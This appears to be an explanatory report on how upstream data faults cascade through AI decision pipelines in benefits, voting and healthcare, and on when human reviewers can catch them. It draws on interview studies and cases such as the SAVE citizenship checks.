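# Cascading data failures in high-stakes AI and the reliability of human oversight

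## Data pipelines, decisions and the human reviewer

Benefits agencies, hospitals, banks and courts use AI systems to help make decisions about people, such as whose claim needs a closer look, who gets a loan and whose scan a specialist should read first. Each of these systems depends on a data pipeline, the sequence of steps by which an organisation collects and labels data, joins it with other data, feeds it to a model and turns the result into a decision. A fault at an early step can pass unnoticed through the later ones and lead to a wrong decision about a person. Many organisations put a human reviewer near the end of the pipeline to prevent this. Whether the reviewer can do so depends a good deal on where the reviewer's information comes from, as an invented case illustrates.

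A woman loses her job at a bakery and claims an income benefit, correctly reporting that she has no wages. The benefits agency checks claims against the tax office's income records, which still list her as employed because the tax office has not yet processed the bakery's notice that she left. A model at the agency compares her claim with that record, computes a high probability of misreported income and flags the claim. An official opens the file, sees in the same tax record a wage that she did not declare, and confirms the flag, so the agency stops her payments.

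The official was not careless. Most people who read that file would have done the same.

### From source record to appeal

The pipeline in this case begins with the employment entry at the tax office. This is the source record, the original entry on which later steps rely. It was true when a clerk made it and became false when the woman left the bakery. The tax office is upstream of the model, meaning earlier in the pipeline, and the official is downstream, meaning later.

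The tax office then sends the benefits agency a copy of its records, which may include the wage but omit the date someone last confirmed it. That date is part of the record's provenance, which covers where the data came from, when someone last confirmed it and what happened to it on the way. Without the date, an entry from last week looks the same as one from last year.

The model was trained earlier, on other people's claims. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual steps: collect data, prepare it, build a model, evaluate it, choose how to turn its output into a usable answer, and deploy it. Each past claim in the training data needs a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. Labels are often proxies for what the builders want to know. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using "arrested" as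 a proxy for "committed a crime". A benefits agency does much the same when it uses "an official confirmed the flag" as a proxy for "the claimant misreported income". If officials confirmed some past flags because of out-of-date records, the model learns to treat a mismatch with the tax record as stronger evidence of fraud than it is. Testing the model on claims held back from training will not expose the problem, because their labels come from the same officials.

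When the woman applies, the pipeline combines her claim with the tax office's current record of her to form the live input. The model turns this into a score, and a threshold that somebody chose in advance determines whether an official looks at the claim. So out-of-date records can affect her case through both the labels of past claims and her own data.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the benefits case supports this distinction. The score is a prediction, and the flag is a recommendation. It becomes a decision only when the official confirms it, and the payment system then executes that decision. The claimant can then appeal. If she sends in the bakery's letter confirming her last day, the file will contain, for the first time, evidence that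 did not pass through the tax office. If she does not appeal, the agency closes the file as a confirmed case of misreporting, and that outcome may become a label in the next model's training data. Suresh and Guttag describe the whole process as cyclic because decisions influenced by a model change the data collected afterwards.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a pipeline with most of the same steps. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. An advance is money that new claimants can request before their first regular payment. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, and in live use the model takes claim data as input. An employee approves or declines high-risk requests, and the claimant can appeal through the usual process.

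Unlike the invented agency, DWP keeps the employee from seeing the score or knowing that the model picked the case, and it mixes high-risk cases with cases from a control group. The score is therefore unlikely to sway the employee, but a wrong entry in the claim data still could if the employee reads the same entry. DWP states that the employee reviews "all available and relevant information", but it withholds the description of its datasets under a freedom-of-information exemption, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that information comes from a separate source.

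Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, call failures of this type data cascades, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". A cascade differs from an ordinary data error because its effects compound. In the benefits case, a flag, a decision, a loss of income and possibly a false label all build on one tax record entry. If a clerk had corrected the record before anyone used it, the error would not have become a cascade. Cascades are hard to diagnose partly because the people who notice the damage usually work downstream, with measures of the whole system's performance, and a change in those measures can seldom be traced to a particular upstream entry.

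### Why the official agreed with the model

Reliability engineers call what went wrong between the model and the official a common cause failure. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, covers failures of several items that people would otherwise consider independent, when all of them result from a single cause. A note to the entry adds that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. For example, a second pump doesn't help in a power cut if it shares a power supply with the first. In a data pipeline, a common-cause error is one fault that makes both the model and whoever checks it wrong. The agency was exposed to such errors because the official it added to catch the model's mistakes was given the same data as the model.

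The official lacked independent evidence, meaning information that did not come through the same faulty step as the model's input. The bakery's letter, a phone call to the bakery or a recent bank statement with no wage on it would have counted. A second government database would have counted only if it did not get its employment data from the tax office. United States law already takes a similar approach to federal benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, an agency that matches records across databases must verify the result before it cuts a benefit, and must let the person contest it.

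Independent evidence differs from independent judgement, and a reviewer can easily have one while believing they have both. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test for independent judgement by asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same view by other means, without the system's way of representing the case. The official in the benefits case passes this test even though the record was wrong, because anyone can compare a declared income with a tax record without using a model.

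It would also be a mistake to attribute the confirmation to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight in public benefits, likewise use a definition that mentions warning signals from other sources. Nothing in the official's file contradicted the flag, so the official had nothing to discount. It would have been automation bias if the bakery's letter had been in the file and the official, seeing the flag, had not bothered to open it. In that case, training, more time per case or a hidden score might well have got the letter read, but none of these would have put a missing letter in the file.

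*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine, as when the official confirms the flag without reading the letter. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Omission errors are easy to forget in a benefits pipeline, since a claim without a flag may never reach an official. The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its article on human oversight, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

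If the official had read the letter and kept the payments going, that would have been an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Officials sometimes reject correct flags, so an override can also be a mistake, and the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well a review works. The catch rate is more useful. It is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects, and calculating it requires finding out which outputs were wrong.

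### Three roles for people

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a broad definition of human oversight as supervision of an AI system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what it does. People can do this from several positions, which Darapaneni and colleagues describe with the common shorthand of a human in the loop, on the loop or over the loop. These names are not very informative. In practice, the roles differ in what each person sees and what each may change.

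| Role | What the person sees | What the person may change | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision (in the loop) | One file at a time, with whatever data the pipeline supplies | This decision, before it takes effect | The official who confirms the flag |
| Watching and stepping in on exceptions (on the loop) | A stream of cases, plus alerts about unusual ones | A decision in progress, or the running of the system | A supervisor who can halt a stopped payment |
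| Reviewing aggregate performance (over the loop) | Totals and trends, such as flags, overrides and successful appeals | Future decisions, through thresholds, retraining or changes to the data supply | An analyst who goes through the month's appeals |

The approver and the monitor differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate, because no decision comes out without the approver's contribution, and the monitor to a switch, because the system carries on unless the monitor intervenes. On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. Periodic review normally changes only later decisions. But if the agency waited for a weekly review before stopping any payments, the reviewer could still prevent an individual claimant from wrongly losing a payment, so it matters whether the review comes before the decision takes effect.

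According to Darapaneni and colleagues, approvers with heavy caseloads typically start to rubber-stamp, monitors lose vigilance, and analysts who review aggregates learn of individual harm late. An out-of-date source record is hard for all three to catch even when they are working well. The approver sees a complete and consistent file. The monitor is looking for unusual cases, and this one looks like an ordinary case of undeclared income. The analyst probably has the best chance, since a run of successful appeals involving the same employer or the same week's transfer would stand out, but by then the agency has already stopped the payments.

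A reviewer can have information without the authority to act on it. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, which keeps a person informed, from a control loop, in which the person's action affects the outcome. Someone who receives a monthly report on the model but cannot change anything is only in the information loop. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask both whether overseers have the right information and whether they are able to act. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) list "fictional human oversight" as a hidden risk and warn that review may be nominal where reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

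Authority also varies in scope. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) classifies it as operational, supervisory or audit. In the benefits agency, the official's authority is operational and covers one claim. If the official reads the letter and overrides the flag, one woman's payments resume, but the tax office's record stays the same and may well trigger another flag next month. The data supply can be corrected only if someone with wider authority hears about the problem. Gaube and colleagues provide for this with three layers of oversight, in which a person at one layer can report a problem to another. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers retrain the system or redesign the task. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations.

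Small organisations often give one person two of these jobs, so that the official who decides claims is also the model's nominal overseer. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem because someone who works within the process may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest placing a structurally independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

### What makes a use high-stakes

Many systems use out-of-date records without much consequence. A shop that recommends winter coats to someone who has moved to the tropics loses a sale. Sambasivan and colleagues reserve the term "high-stakes" for domains with safety impacts on living beings, in which they include credit assessment as well as medicine and road safety. Serious harm is the obvious criterion, and an interrupted benefit meets it for a household with no savings.

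Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as Darapaneni and colleagues summarise it, sorts government systems into four impact levels by how reversible the effects are, how long they last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have. Two systems with equally accurate models can therefore be assigned different levels. DWP points out that a claimant who is refused an advance can ask for another, and that the refusal does not automatically cause the underlying claim to fail. This limits the harm from a mistake if the claimant knows this and can wait. A right of appeal is weaker when the decision letter does not identify the record behind the decision, because the claimant has to guess what to disprove.

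The remaining criterion is feedback. A company that ranks advertisements finds out within seconds whether anyone clicked. A bank that rejects a borrower never learns whether they would have repaid, and a benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals. If the model flags a claim, the official agrees and nobody complains, the agency counts the decision as a success. Late or missing feedback is arguably the most troublesome of the three features for anyone designing a review, because it removes the evidence that the review is failing.

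In the invented case, several people were in a position to know that the record was wrong. The bakery knew the woman's last day and had reported it. The tax office had the notice in its backlog. The benefits agency's data team could have become suspicious if the transfer had included the date of last confirmation. The engineers who trained the model could not have known anything about this particular entry, and neither could the official from what the screen showed. The claimant knew from the start, but nobody asked her before the payments stopped. Anyone who places a reviewer in a pipeline, or judges an existing arrangement, needs to be able to work through the steps in the same way and identify where a person could have known about the error.

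## What practitioners report about data cascades

Most of what researchers know about data cascades comes from interviews with people who build AI systems. Sambasivan and colleagues, who named the problem, interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 lived in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Most were engineers or startup founders. Health was the most common field, with 19 people. Others built systems to assess loans and insurance claims, detect crop disease or predict where poachers would strike.

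Of the 53 practitioners, 92% described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a single project. Some cascades harmed the communities that the systems served, but others ended in a discarded dataset, a second round of data collection or an abandoned project. The 92% figure therefore covers much more than wrong decisions about people, such as the one about the woman from the bakery.

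### Four triggers

Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by trigger. The table gives the share of participants who reported each trigger and how teams usually noticed the problem.

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) | How teams usually noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle contact with the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% | Poor performance after deployment |
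| Missing domain expertise | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% | Poor performance, or a late conversation with experts |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% | Poor performance, or a damaged relationship with a partner |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% | Manual review of single records, mostly by chance |

Physical conditions caused problems because teams tended to train models on clean data and then run them on messy data. Developers of a road-safety system in India reported that if the weather moved a camera even slightly, the system could stop detecting traffic violations. Another Indian developer explained that a drop of oil or water could blur a medical image enough for a model to mistake the blur for cancer. Changes in people's lives also caused problems. One American researcher recalled a medication tracker for older adults that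 stopped receiving data from a user because the user had died. The model could not account for the missing data, even though it was the most important information available in that case.

Because they lacked domain expertise, developers made decisions about data they did not understand well. A team in India deployed a model to predict poaching locations, and the patrollers disputed its predictions. When the developers worked through the problem with the patrollers, they learned that the data omitted most past poaching attacks. Patrols that followed the model would have concentrated on some areas and left others exposed. In this case, people downstream caught an upstream fault, presumably because their work on the ground gave them independent evidence, though this is a single anecdote.

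Expertise is also hard to add after the data has been recorded. A practitioner in credit assessment estimated that 10–15% of an insurer's past claim decisions, which were used as labels, were wrong. Two assessors could disagree about the same claim, and nobody could correct the old decisions. The invented benefits agency had much the same problem with its officials' past confirmations.

Conflicting rewards arise because the people who collect data often gain nothing from collecting it well. Data collection was extra work for nurses, patrollers and farmers who already had full-time jobs. On one wildlife project, collectors often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour when the model needed one every five minutes. A community health worker in India told a startup founder that the monthly salary stayed at 3,000 rupees however good the data was. A few field workers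 invented entries. Higher pay did not reliably solve this, because it sometimes encouraged people to collect too many examples of one kind, which skewed the data.

Poor documentation was the least common trigger, but it could cause serious losses. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because descriptions of the data were missing and collaborators changed its structure without understanding the context. By contrast, an aquaculture team working in a rare Nordic ocean environment wrote a data plan in advance and took field notes detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break. That note helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

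Participants in Africa reported missing expertise and conflicting rewards much more often than those in the United States. This makes sense given that American teams could mostly start from existing sources such as satellite images, while most teams elsewhere had to collect data from scratch through field partners. However, the groups are so small that one person more or fewer changes an African figure by seven percentage points.

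### Late discovery and early prevention

The cascades that took longest to surface, up to two or three years, came from AI systems' contact with the physical world, and teams almost always found them in production. When a model performs well on clean data, its developers have little reason to worry before deployment, but the equipment may later change slowly and out of sight. One participant's team in India had cut into underground water pipes to insert sensors, which made it hard to tell when the readings had started to drift. Teams also relied on scores such as accuracy, which measure how well a model fits its data but give little indication of whether that data matches real conditions.

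Sambasivan and colleagues do not report how delays were distributed, so two to three years is best read as the slow end of the range. A delay that long still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who joined such a project in its first year could spend a long time approving outputs based on a faulty sensor before anyone upstream knew of the fault.

The paper also argues that teams could have avoided many cascades. The teams with the fewest cascades got feedback at every step, ran their models often, kept clear documentation, monitored incoming data and worked closely with domain experts and field partners. One healthcare practitioner in India gave data collectors live indicators of data quality and reported that the collectors became more conscious of quality as they worked. A few teams added noisy images to their training data so that their models would work better with dirty lenses and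 poor light.

This is reasonable evidence for trying such steps, but it comes from comparing teams' own accounts of their projects. A team that can phone a cancer specialist probably also has more money and time, and either could explain why it had fewer cascades. Sambasivan and colleagues say that avoiding cascades depends on accessible experts, funding, relaxed deadlines and stable regulation. Nobody has run the same project with and without these steps, so the study doesn't show how many cascades any one of them would prevent.

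### What the percentages can support

The 92% is the share of interviewees who described at least one data cascade, not a failure rate for high-stakes AI. Someone who described one troubled project counts towards it, however many of their other projects went well. Sambasivan and colleagues chose participants for their relevant work and found them through developer communities, professional networks, personal contacts and referrals. They then recorded the triggers, impacts and warning signs reported in each transcript.

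The bias could run in either direction. The interviewers asked directly about the effects of data quality, which may have brought out more bad experiences than a neutral question would have. But practitioners could not report cascades they had not noticed, and some of the most severe had gone unnoticed for years. Pandemic travel restrictions also kept the researchers from watching people work, so they could not compare the accounts with what happened.

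The study did not measure reviewers' performance, which is its most important gap for anyone deciding where to place human review. The participants were mainly developers and technical leads. Their accounts make it likely that upstream faults are common enough to plan for, but don't show how often reviewers catch them. The later interview studies have the same gap.

Studies in this field commonly rely on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners. Of these, 106 used interviews, while only two ran controlled experiments and three observed people in their working context. About 80% of the papers included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, which makes the 23 participants from India unusual. The review left out studies that looked only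 at public-sector developers, and evidence about companies may not fully apply to a benefits agency, which has different deadlines, suppliers and legal duties.

### Why data work is neglected

The title of the 2021 paper, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", quotes a healthcare practitioner in India. Participants explained that new models bring publications, jobs and prestige, while careful data work is hard to see and seldom earns a promotion. Clients expected high performance but did not want to pay for good data, and some practitioners responded by tuning models to look impressive in demonstrations. University courses did not help, because they mostly used small, clean datasets prepared by others.

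Practitioners had much the same complaint five years later. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union between April and December 2025. Participants described data work as necessary but rarely planned, resourced or rewarded. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only after something had gone wrong, and the diagrams were still incomplete. Another engineer wanted to fix a model that performed badly for some groups, but had to negotiate the fix with the business, which wanted to keep the model live.

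Practitioners' motives help explain why some data faults last. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 practitioners across 24 EU countries for *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*. Asked why they dealt with data problems, 68% chose the effect on model performance, the most common reason. But a team that looks for data faults only when performance drops would miss one like the benefits agency's, because that fault had also distorted the labels used for testing.

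Practitioners also sometimes adopt safeguards and then drop them because of the extra work. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that built a storage procedure requiring colleagues to document every new dataset, then gave it up as too much of a burden. Another practitioner tried a tool that kept past versions of training data and abandoned it within weeks, partly because managers saw no value in it. Both measures would have helped whoever had to trace a fault months later, but the extra work fell to the people entering the data.

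Most of these accounts come from people who use data rather than produce it, so it would be unfair to conclude that field workers simply lack motivation. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) draws on a questionnaire from a project that involved workers as co-producers. The questionnaire documented insecure conditions across several companies and countries, which the industry's secrecy had hidden. A worker in those conditions may have little reason to slow down and query a doubtful label.

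*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary of the 2021 study, proposes rewarding employees for maintaining datasets, giving research on data more room at conferences and developing standard measures of data quality. These proposals follow from the interviews, but none of the studies here tested whether changing the rewards reduces the number of cascades.

### What later studies found again

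Côté and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners between July 2022 and February 2023 and analysed 36 of the interviews. They identified 18 recurring problems, many of which the 2020 participants would have recognised. When documentation was missing, practitioners had to guess what a column meant. An entry of "none", for example, could mean there was nothing to record or that someone had forgotten to fill it in. Labels changed meaning when new people joined a labelling team or when the instructions changed, a problem the paper calls annotation drift. At one company, an automatic data-processing job failed and nobody noticed for several days, so the model trained only on old data.

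The study also gives more attention to outside suppliers. One weather service found a broken sensor and corrected its old recordings without notice, leaving a customer with a model trained on values that no longer appeared in the source. Another 21 practitioners rated how often they met each of the 18 problems. Unreliable external data providers and difficulty judging a dataset's quality were among the three most often rated as frequent. The results are skewed towards one type of company, since 14 of the 36 interviewees worked for the same Montreal consultancy. They also come mostly from the technology sector, which suggests that data faults occur outside high-stakes uses too, even if the consequences there are different.

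Documentation is a recurring complaint. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 41% of respondents chose lack of documentation as a challenge, about twice the 20.8% in the 2021 study. This difference does not show whether the problem has become worse, because the survey respondents picked from a list of possible challenges, whereas the 2021 figure is the share of interviewees who described a cascade set off by poor documentation. Missing critical values (43%) and incorrect values (33%) were also common answers in the survey.

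Practitioners describe gaps in responsibility for data as it passes between teams. A data science manager told Wang and Groth that by the time data arrives from upstream, "no one really knows who validated what". A data scientist at a bank joked that retracing a dataset's full history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026 and found a similar problem. Individual teams owned a data source, a model or a check, but nobody owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

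In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues emphasised neglected data work, which better habits and rewards might improve. Gopinath and colleagues later found that faults also spread in mature development environments, and argue that they become harder to trace once a model has learned from the data. Both explanations are probably right, but the second implies that diligent teams will still have cascades. Nine of the 16 participants in the newer study were from the car industry, so it is less certain how far its findings extend to hospitals or banks.

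In the same study's example of physical brittleness, a product owner who analysed data from vehicle fleets explained that the most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which the participant said accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. Every record in such a dataset might be accurate, in which case a reviewer who checked the records one by one would find nothing wrong.

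### Labels made by models and the memory of agents

In the 2020 interviews, the data came mainly from sensors, existing records and human collectors, but four years later models were producing much of it. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 practitioners and ten experts in responsible AI at 14 American organisations between May and August 2024. The practitioners used one model to write training examples for another, to invent test cases and to score the other model's answers, which people used to do. Some did not at first think of these scores as data, so it is doubtful that their ordinary data checks covered them.

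Checking had not kept up, and the most common method was to scroll through some examples and see whether they made sense. One practitioner, who built automated safety tests, said colleagues did not want to do the validation because everything was urgent. Another practitioner's simulator produced responses that were all about tacos, and a manual check showed that a single example had overridden other instructions. That fault was easy to notice, but a slight bias in how the model described an ethnic group would have been much harder to spot by scrolling.

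Some teams also used models to check data. One participant in the study by Kapania and colleagues described accepting generated data if the model that produced it reported more than 90% confidence, and recognised that the logic was circular. Gopinath and colleagues give a subtler example from the car industry. Annotators sometimes marked a road lane in the wrong place in laser-scan data. Automatic scripts could not detect this error, and there were too many scans for people to inspect. One engineer's team therefore trained a model on the annotations, ran it over the whole dataset and sent back the sequences where its output differed most from the labels.

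Comparing labels with the predictions of a model trained on them is a useful way to find occasional mistakes among mostly correct labels. It works much less well for a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the model learns the same mistake and its predictions match the faulty labels, which is a common-cause error. Human inspection of a separate sample would help only if the inspectors did not share the annotators' misunderstanding.

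Data from models is sometimes the better choice. One participant in the same study trusted simulated depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the outdoor estimates were unreliable. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare events. Reviewers need to know which values were measured, which came from a model, and whether anyone compared the two.

The newest concern is the information that agents gather and keep. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and its own earlier outputs. It may retrieve documents while it works and store notes for later. One data and AI architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent whose memory had become corrupted. The agent responded strangely until someone cleared its memory and reloaded the codebase. Correcting a source dataset would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in what the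 agent had accumulated while working. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in depth, so the interviews cannot show how common such faults are. They do suggest that organisations had started using these memories before deciding who should look after them.

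## How an upstream error reaches a decision

As the benefits case showed, an error can reach a decision through the applicant's record or through the labels used to train the model. A reviewer who checks the applicant's file against outside evidence may find a wrong entry, but cannot find a mistake in the training labels that way. Where a human check can catch an error therefore depends on the route the error takes.

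### Out-of-date source records

Problems like the one with the bakery worker's tax record occur on a much larger scale in a real system, the United States Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Agencies once used SAVE mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, DHS expanded it so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. SAVE matches records and has no trained model, but an old entry passes through it in the same way.

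The Texas Tribune and ProPublica jointly traced how SAVE came to flag citizens as noncitizens. SAVE first checks the Social Security Administration's citizenship data. People born abroad often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and their record may never be updated. If it lists a voter as a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it can't always find the same person there. Some of the most accurate records belonged to DHS, but searching them required an immigration identifier that DHS could not always locate. SAVE could therefore flag a citizen as a noncitizen even when DHS had a record of their citizenship.

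Missouri told county clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the flags. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked up the registration forms of her county's 74 flagged voters. The second form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. In January 2026 the state issued revised lists, which cut Boone County's total to 33 and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133.

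Lennon's paperwork was independent evidence because it had not come through the Social Security data. Some Texas counties found similar evidence at the state's Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driving licence. Travis County learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already given the department this proof. Several other counties had not thought to ask the department. SAVE also correctly identified some noncitizens, including people whom election staff had registered by mistake. Across the 97 Texas counties that gave the reporters usable data, more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens, and the true share may be higher because some citizens probably ignored the letters.

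*Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (FactCheck.org, 2026) reports that DHS had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators out of 49.5 million registrations checked, or 0.02%. Even a small error rate in a search of this size affects many people. *US: New Hurdles to Having Votes Counted* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed states to keep using SAVE for the time being, and that in October Utah sent ballots with only federal races to more than 4,000 flagged voters who had not replied to a letter.

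### Values lost in a join

Pipelines often join two tables by matching an identifier. If a person's identifiers differ between the tables, the join finds no match, and a later step may fill in the missing value with a zero. In a benefits file, a rent of zero could then mean either that the household pays no rent or that its housing record was not matched. The official cannot tell which unless the pipeline marks missing values differently from true zeros.

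*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a data fault affecting a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. The model uses counts of recent activity. When a failed join separates some users from their listening records, their counts become zero. Subscribers who are about to leave also listen less, so the fault looks like a real change in behaviour.

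The paper distinguishes the true value, X, from the recorded value, X*. If subscribers really listen less, X changes, and so does their chance of leaving. A failed join changes only how X is recorded as X*. The subscribers are as likely to stay as before, but the model now receives the same input for an active subscriber as for one who has stopped listening.

This makes it hard to judge how well a live model is working before the true outcomes arrive. One established method assumes that the population has changed, and reweights old cases with known outcomes until they resemble the new ones. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model raises false alarms or misses real cases. When they simulated a drop in listening, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When they instead simulated a failed join by setting activity to zero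 for a random half of the rows, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that nothing had changed (0.09). Another method assumes that only the recording has changed. It worked well for the failed join but was off by 0.41 when behaviour really changed. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

An engineer has to find out which step changed before choosing a repair, because retraining may help when the population has changed, but a broken join has to be fixed. The size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns might do little harm, while a short delay in one important input could do a lot. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026), which compares 14 models on two datasets, similarly starts from the premise that a dataset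 with certain errors may work well for one model and badly for another. An engineer who is alerted that 3% of values are missing therefore still doesn't know how many decisions are wrong.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A wrong label distorts a model during training, so it can affect applicants whose own records contain no errors. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and it improves when she adds many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rarely picks women. He also collects more examples, but the results don't change, because his labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and more ratings from the same people contain the same prejudice.

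Collecting more examples partly cancels out random labelling mistakes, but not consistent ones. Suresh and Guttag also mention using the pain medication a doctor prescribed as a proxy for the patient's pain. If doctors tend to undertreat some group of patients, a model trained on prescriptions will learn to underestimate that group's pain. A doctor with the same habit who reviews the output will probably find it reasonable. This is a common-cause error even though the patient's record is accurate and the doctor has examined the patient.

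### Live data that differs from training data

A model trained on correct data can still give wrong results if the live pipeline calculates an input differently. Suppose the benefits agency trained its model on monthly income, and a new payroll feed supplies weekly pay under the same column name. Every value is accurate, but a claimant who earns £400 a week looks like one who earns £400 a month. An American child-welfare screening tool also produced wrong risk scores because its live system calculated inputs incorrectly.

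*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes less obvious versions of this problem. In one, a model trained on a miscalibrated input adjusts to the wrong values. If the team that owns the input later corrects it without telling anyone, the model's predictions may suddenly get worse.

In another of their examples, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves both old and new numbers in its model to ease the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, with no reason to think anything still depends on it.

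Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the model a frozen copy of an input until someone has tested the updated version. This prevents unexpected changes to the input, but they note that the copy may become stale, so the agency would have replaced one route for errors with another. Hospitals routinely face changes in their input data. The review article *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists updated medical devices, new clinical guidelines and altered administrative practices among the reasons live data drifts from the data a model learned from.

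### Models that feed other models

One model's output often becomes the next model's input. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into possible captions, and a reranker chose the best one. The language model had no access to the photograph, so if the detector listed an object that wasn't there, the language model couldn't check the list against the picture.

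Blame is hard to assign in such a system. One caption mentioned a nonexistent blender because the detector had suggested the word with a fairly low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence over better ones. Tracing a fault also takes longer as possible causes multiply. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) calculate that n possible data faults and m possible model faults give n × m possible fault locations, so ten of each would give a hundred.

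*Exactness at Inference* gives a limit on how far numerical errors can grow along a chain. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes each stage k by the error it adds, εₖ, and by the most it can magnify an error that it receives, Lₖ. The total error after that stage then satisfies

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ × eₖ₋₁

If every stage adds at most 1 unit of error and can double the error it receives, the total error can reach 1 unit after one stage, 3 after two and 7 after three. If every stage instead halves the error it receives, the total after three stages is at most 1.75 units. Early errors therefore matter most in pipelines whose later stages magnify differences. A threshold is the extreme case, because a tiny change in a score can cause a claim to be flagged.

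Some systems recover from errors by themselves. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models automated vehicles, in which an error in one module passes almost at once to the next. Its effect then fades exponentially as new sensor data replaces the old. A benefits pipeline lacks this protection because a tax record is not updated until someone processes the bakery's notice.

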